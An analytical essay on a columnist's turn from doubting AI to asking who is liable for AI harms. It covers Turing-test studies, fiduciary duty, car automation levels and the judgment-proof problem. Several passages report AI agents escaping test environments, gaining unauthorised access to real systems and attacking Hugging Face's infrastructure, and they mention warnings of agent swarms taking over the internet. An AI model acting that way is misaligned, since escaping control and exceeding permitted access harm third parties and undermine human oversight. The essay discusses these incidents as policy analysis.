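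Evidence of autonomy has to come from what a system does, such as the conduct of the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing what an AI system can accomplish in the world, whether or not anyone takes it for a person.

### What AI has done since

Kessler predicted that technology's enthusiasts would soon declare the Turing test passed, and they did. The strongest evidence came from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Participants, who were students and paid online volunteers, spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young, slangy internet user, participants chose it over the real person 73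 per cent of the time. They chose it 36 per cent of the time without that persona, and chose ELIZA, a chatbot then almost sixty years old, 23 per cent of the time.

These numbers support Kessler's view that the test measures imitation. GPT-4.5 scored twice as high with a persona as without one, though the model was the same. ELIZA's score also suggests that five minutes is too short for many people to expose a very simple program. Responding to the excitement over a new Turing-test study, Marcus similarly argued in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling many people some of the time doesn't mean fooling a trained judge. RealClearBooks' *The Year in Slop* (2025) accepted that ChatGPT had passed but added that the new era was "not necessarily one of superhuman intelligence".

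Some academics, as well as enthusiasts in the technology business, now claim that AGI has arrived. *Turing cycles* (2026) discusses a *Nature* article in which four academics argue that current AI already has general intelligence. Others think the term "AGI" is no longer useful. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) calls AGI "a term of hype" and proposes a new test for it.

Results on long tasks are stronger evidence against Kessler's idea that computers win only in worlds of defined rules. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. That November it was up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, according to METR (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting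 harder to measure*. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so Kessler could say that they still resemble games. But METR also found progress on work that is hard to score. These results measure how well models do the work they are given, so they cannot show whether models would pursue something else if left alone.

ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test of Kessler's claim, because it consists of small game-like worlds whose rules the player must discover by acting. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve all of them, while leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. These worlds do have rules, and they are far simpler than ordinary life. Still, the models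 were not given the "defined rules" that Kessler thought computers depended on.

Mathematics has precise rules, but unlike chess it is not finite, because a proof can be any length. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That settled half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The proof goes well beyond the "rudimentary reasoning" that Kessler conceded to AI, though software can check exactly whether a proof is correct, and such exact checks are rare in daily life.

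A month earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had accepted that AI can solve major problems but insisted that the real aim is understanding. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), is compatible with Kessler's belief that machines do not think. But a lack of understanding would not make a system that could solve such problems any safer if it used that ability to pursue the wrong goal.

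## 2024 to 2026: from extinction to legal liability

In 2024 Kessler was still writing about the limits of the technology, in the column "AI Can't Teach AI New Tricks". By August 2026 he was asking what AI companies owe their users, in a column whose web address reads "does AI have a fiduciary duty", presumably its title. In "The Real AI Fear: Lawyers", published on 27 September, Kessler (2026) recalled suggesting in August that AI companies are "covered by common-law fiduciary responsibility". The September column moves from the duties of AI companies to the wider question of who pays when AI does harm.

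### Do AI companies owe their users loyalty?

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the interest of someone who relies on you. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers have this duty because their clients cannot easily check their work. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of a patient, who has to trust that the doctor is not lying and has no glaring conflict of interest. Ordinary sellers owe their customers much less. A car dealer may recommend the model that earns the biggest commission, as long as the dealer doesn't lie about it. If AI companies are fiduciaries, a company that designed a chatbot to keep lonely people talking, for its own profit and against their interests, might be breaching its duty to them.

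An AI system cannot owe this duty itself. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems lack legal personality and so cannot take on fiduciary obligations, hold property or bear responsibility. Kessler's wording avoids this problem by putting the duty on the companies.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, explains why developers might owe users a fiduciary duty. A developer controls an assistant's behaviour, memory and personality and can change them at any time. Users cannot inspect the training data or verify that the system serves their interests, and they come to rely on it as they confide in it over months. Lange accepts that such power is not enough, since employers have it over employees without being their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest,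 and the user must reasonably rely on that. A company can do this without a contract, by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned for the user. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant can meet this test if someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal information, and that a disclaimer in the contract need not cancel the duty.

Courts may not accept this reasoning, or may accept it only for some products. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, writes that "a doctor bot is not a doctor" and that whether a fiduciary duty applies depends on how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself and how people use it. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection in 2019 to a similar proposal for social media companies. They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may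 depend on keeping users engaged, and that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with those duties. Even in finance, where human advisers have long had fiduciary duties, work on building these standards into AI systems is at an early stage. Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026) describes a paper that proposes a research agenda for doing so. Kessler's suggestion that the common law already covers AI companies is therefore contested.

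A fiduciary duty would also do little about the dangers in the doom argument, because a company would owe it only to its users. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was not relying on OpenAI's agents for advice when they attacked its systems in 2026. An AI system could also be perfectly loyal to a user who wanted to hurt other people. Strangers need ordinary liability law, which makes people and companies pay for harm they cause, usually through carelessness or a defective product.

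### "Who's liable?"

Kessler's September column followed three weeks of unusually public alarm. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). That summer both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Days after Coxon resigned, the head of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development and that a group of agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agreeing limits among companies in democracies,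 and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

Kessler advised "ignoring the noise and filtering everything through the question: Who's liable?" The noise included the escaped agents, human extinction and Amodei's essay.

But some of this noise matters for liability. A court is more likely to find a company careless if the company foresaw the harm, and it may add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, if the company knowingly disregarded the danger. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expected countless court fights over AI "with a historic paper trail to tap". Amodei's essay could form part of that trail, because in it a company's chief executive describes a danger in some detail.

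### The car analogy

Kessler calls OpenAI and Anthropic the Mercedes and BMW of AI because he thinks all four companies increasingly fear liability. In Level 2 automated driving, software controls the steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road. In Level 3, the driver can read a book or send messages but must be ready to take over when the car signals. Kessler expects a court to blame the driver for a Level 2 crash and the carmaker for a Level 3 crash. He reports that BMW and Mercedes paused Level 3 in 2026 and went back to Level 2, "citing costs", but is "convinced the real reason is liability".

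Kessler infers this from the companies' incentives, but the history of Level 3 gives some reason to doubt it. He dates the German approvals to 2024, but Mercedes received its first in December 2021, so it had faced the legal risk for years before the pause. Level 3 also requires additional sensors and backup systems for steering and braking, and drivers can use it only on certain roads and in suitable conditions. High costs and few buyers could explain the decision without any new fear of the courts. The two explanations overlap, however, because a carmaker that expects to pay damages has to count them as a cost.

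German law also complicates the division of blame. The registered keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries it causes even if nobody drove carelessly, and compulsory insurance pays the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the carmaker if the driving system was defective.

The analogy does fit AI products in how closely users supervise them. Someone who checks every answer from a chatbot is in the position of a Level 2 driver, while someone who leaves an agent to work alone for hours is closer to Level 3. Companies that tell users to check the output are in effect asking them to accept the Level 2 driver's responsibility. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves" and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's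 own business. The ruling supports Kessler's expectation that companies will have to answer for what their systems do, though it concerned published words and not the actions of an agent.

If Kessler is right about the carmakers, his example also shows a weakness of liability. BMW and Mercedes would have avoided liability by returning responsibility to the driver, which makes the roads safer only if an attentive person using a Level 2 system drives better than the Level 3 system. AI companies could similarly protect themselves by adding warnings and disclaimers without making their models safer.

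### How liability deters harm, and when it is enough

Liability makes a company count other people's losses as its own. Suppose a product has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 million in damage, and a $2 million test would reduce that chance to 1 per cent. The test lowers the expected damage from $5 million to $1 million. A company that never pays for the damage saves nothing by testing, but one that always pays saves an expected $4 million by spending $2 million, so it runs the test without an official ordering it.

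Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when liability works better than regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. The point about knowledge supports Kessler's case, since AI laboratories understand their models better than any government agency does. But the doom argument concerns extinction, which no company could pay for and after which nobody could sue.

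Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a new model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, nearly as much as the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected payout is at most $1 billion. Removing the danger for $10 billion would save society $90 billion on balance but leave the company at least $9 billion worse off, so liability alone would not persuade it to act.

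The same company would have good reason to prevent smaller disasters:

| Harm, at a risk of 1 in 1,000 | Expected harm | Most the company can expect to pay | Share of the harm it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100 per cent |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10 per cent |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 1 per cent |
| Human extinction | No agreed figure | Nothing | None |

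Kessler's question is therefore useful for some very large dangers. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth a trillion dollars could in principle pay for that, so the threat of lawsuits should make it careful. But no lawsuit could follow an extinction, however rich the company had been, because no victims, courts or company would be left.

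A defender of Kessler might answer that executives have a reason to prevent extinction even without the threat of lawsuits, because they would die too. That incentive is real, but it does not come from liability. It is also weaker in a race, because an executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may see little personal safety in stopping. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing in this way.

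### Insurance and near misses

Shavell returned to the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Companies that could not pay for the worst outcomes have less reason to be careful and less reason to buy insurance, since much of the cover would be for losses they would never have to pay. One remedy is to make insurance compulsory. An insurer with its own money at stake can inspect a laboratory and charge more if its precautions are poor. This helps only if the insurer can tell good precautions from bad ones, because otherwise a careless laboratory pays the same premium as a careful one. No insurer could cover $100 trillion either, so compulsory insurance would extend liability to larger losses but not to the worst disasters.

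In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy for disasters that nobody can insure against. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, and base the amount on the greater risk the company had taken. The company would pay for that risk while people were still alive to receive the money. Weil would allow such awards even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

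The size of the award depends on how likely a near miss is. To make the company in the example bear the full $100 billion of expected harm, a court would have to set damages for a near miss high enough that the average payout reached that figure. If the model had a 1 in 2 chance of causing a near miss, the award would need to be $200 billion. With a 1 in 10 chance it would be $1 trillion, the company's entire value, and with a 1 in 100 chance it would be $10 trillion, leaving the company judgment-proof again. Weil's remedy therefore works best if dangerous systems usually cause smaller accidents first, as Schneier and Brooks expected, and fails if the first serious accident causes extinction, as Yudkowsky fears.

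OpenAI's escaped agents would have been an obvious test. Amodei noted that they hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, so ordinary compensation would be small even if the danger was great. American courts would find it hard to award much more, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If a victim had lost $10 million, the usual limit would be somewhat below $100 million, far less than the $200 billion in the easiest version of the example.

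### The cases that have reached the courts

In 2026 state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, which offers AI companions. Families have also sued both companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged delusions or contributed to suicides. OpenAI has introduced parental controls for ChatGPT.

Liability law is well suited to harms like these because the victims or their families can be identified, the conversations may survive as evidence, and the company can pay if it loses. The courts still have to decide whether the allegations are true and whether the chatbot caused the harm. But even if the states won completely, the victory would come after people had been hurt, and it would not test whether a laboratory could keep control of a much more capable model.

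The suits also blur the distinction between liability and regulation, because state attorneys general are public officials who usually bring such cases under consumer-protection laws that legislatures have passed. The line under the title of Kessler's column, which may be an editor's wording, contrasts the two: "Liability is much more effective than regulation at pushing companies to be safe." Daily Press' *AI companies must be held liable* (2026), an October newspaper editorial, calls liability laws "one of the oldest forms of corporate regulation".

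### Liability instead of regulation?

Ten days before Kessler's column, Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, complained that people on the "technolibertarian right" were using a sound case for liability as an argument against regulation. He was criticizing the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks. He pointed out that aviation has both liability and regulation, and that passengers would not be safe without rules on aircraft design. Butterick (2026) also uses the example of aviation in *Big AI to humanity*, noting that the agency investigating American air crashes would have little influence without another agency to impose safety rules.

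The best argument for relying on lawsuits came from Senator Josh Hawley, in an exchange with Marcus at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley said that agencies usually end up serving the industries they are supposed to regulate, and suggested that Congress let people sue instead. When Marcus objected that litigation "can take a decade or more", Hawley replied that the threat alone was powerful. If Kessler is right about BMW and Mercedes, they are an example, since they changed course without waiting for a verdict. By September 2026 Hawley wanted both liability and regulation.

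Another advantage of private lawsuits is that they can go ahead when a government is unwilling to act. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs against AI companies, argues that existing federal laws could apply to those companies but that nobody in the federal government will enforce them. Authors and other rights holders have sued without waiting for the government, and he counts 142 copyright cases against AI companies in the United States. But a copyright suit requires that someone has already copied a work. A person who fears that an unreleased model will be dangerous would struggle to bring a case, whereas a regulator can demand tests before anyone is hurt.

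Critics of the AI companies share some of Kessler's suspicion of Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wanted governments to change the incentives through regulation, while Kessler would leave more of the work to the courts, but neither relies on a chief executive's good intentions. In November, Amodei (2026) himself proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI.

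### A change of emphasis

Kessler still rejected the doom argument when he took up liability. In September 2026 he listed human extinction among the things his readers should ignore, much as he had earlier told them not to fall for talk of AGI. He had already taken AI seriously as a technology, but his focus had moved from what machines are to what their makers owe. He can hold that a company should pay for the harm its products do while still denying that those products think.

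The trillion-dollar example shows that liability cannot deal with every danger from AI. A company that could not pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent it, so anyone who relies on lawsuits alone must still argue that a catastrophe of that size is very unlikely. Kessler's argument would have changed more if he meant that liability could deal with any danger, however likely, because he would then no longer need to show that extinction is improbable.
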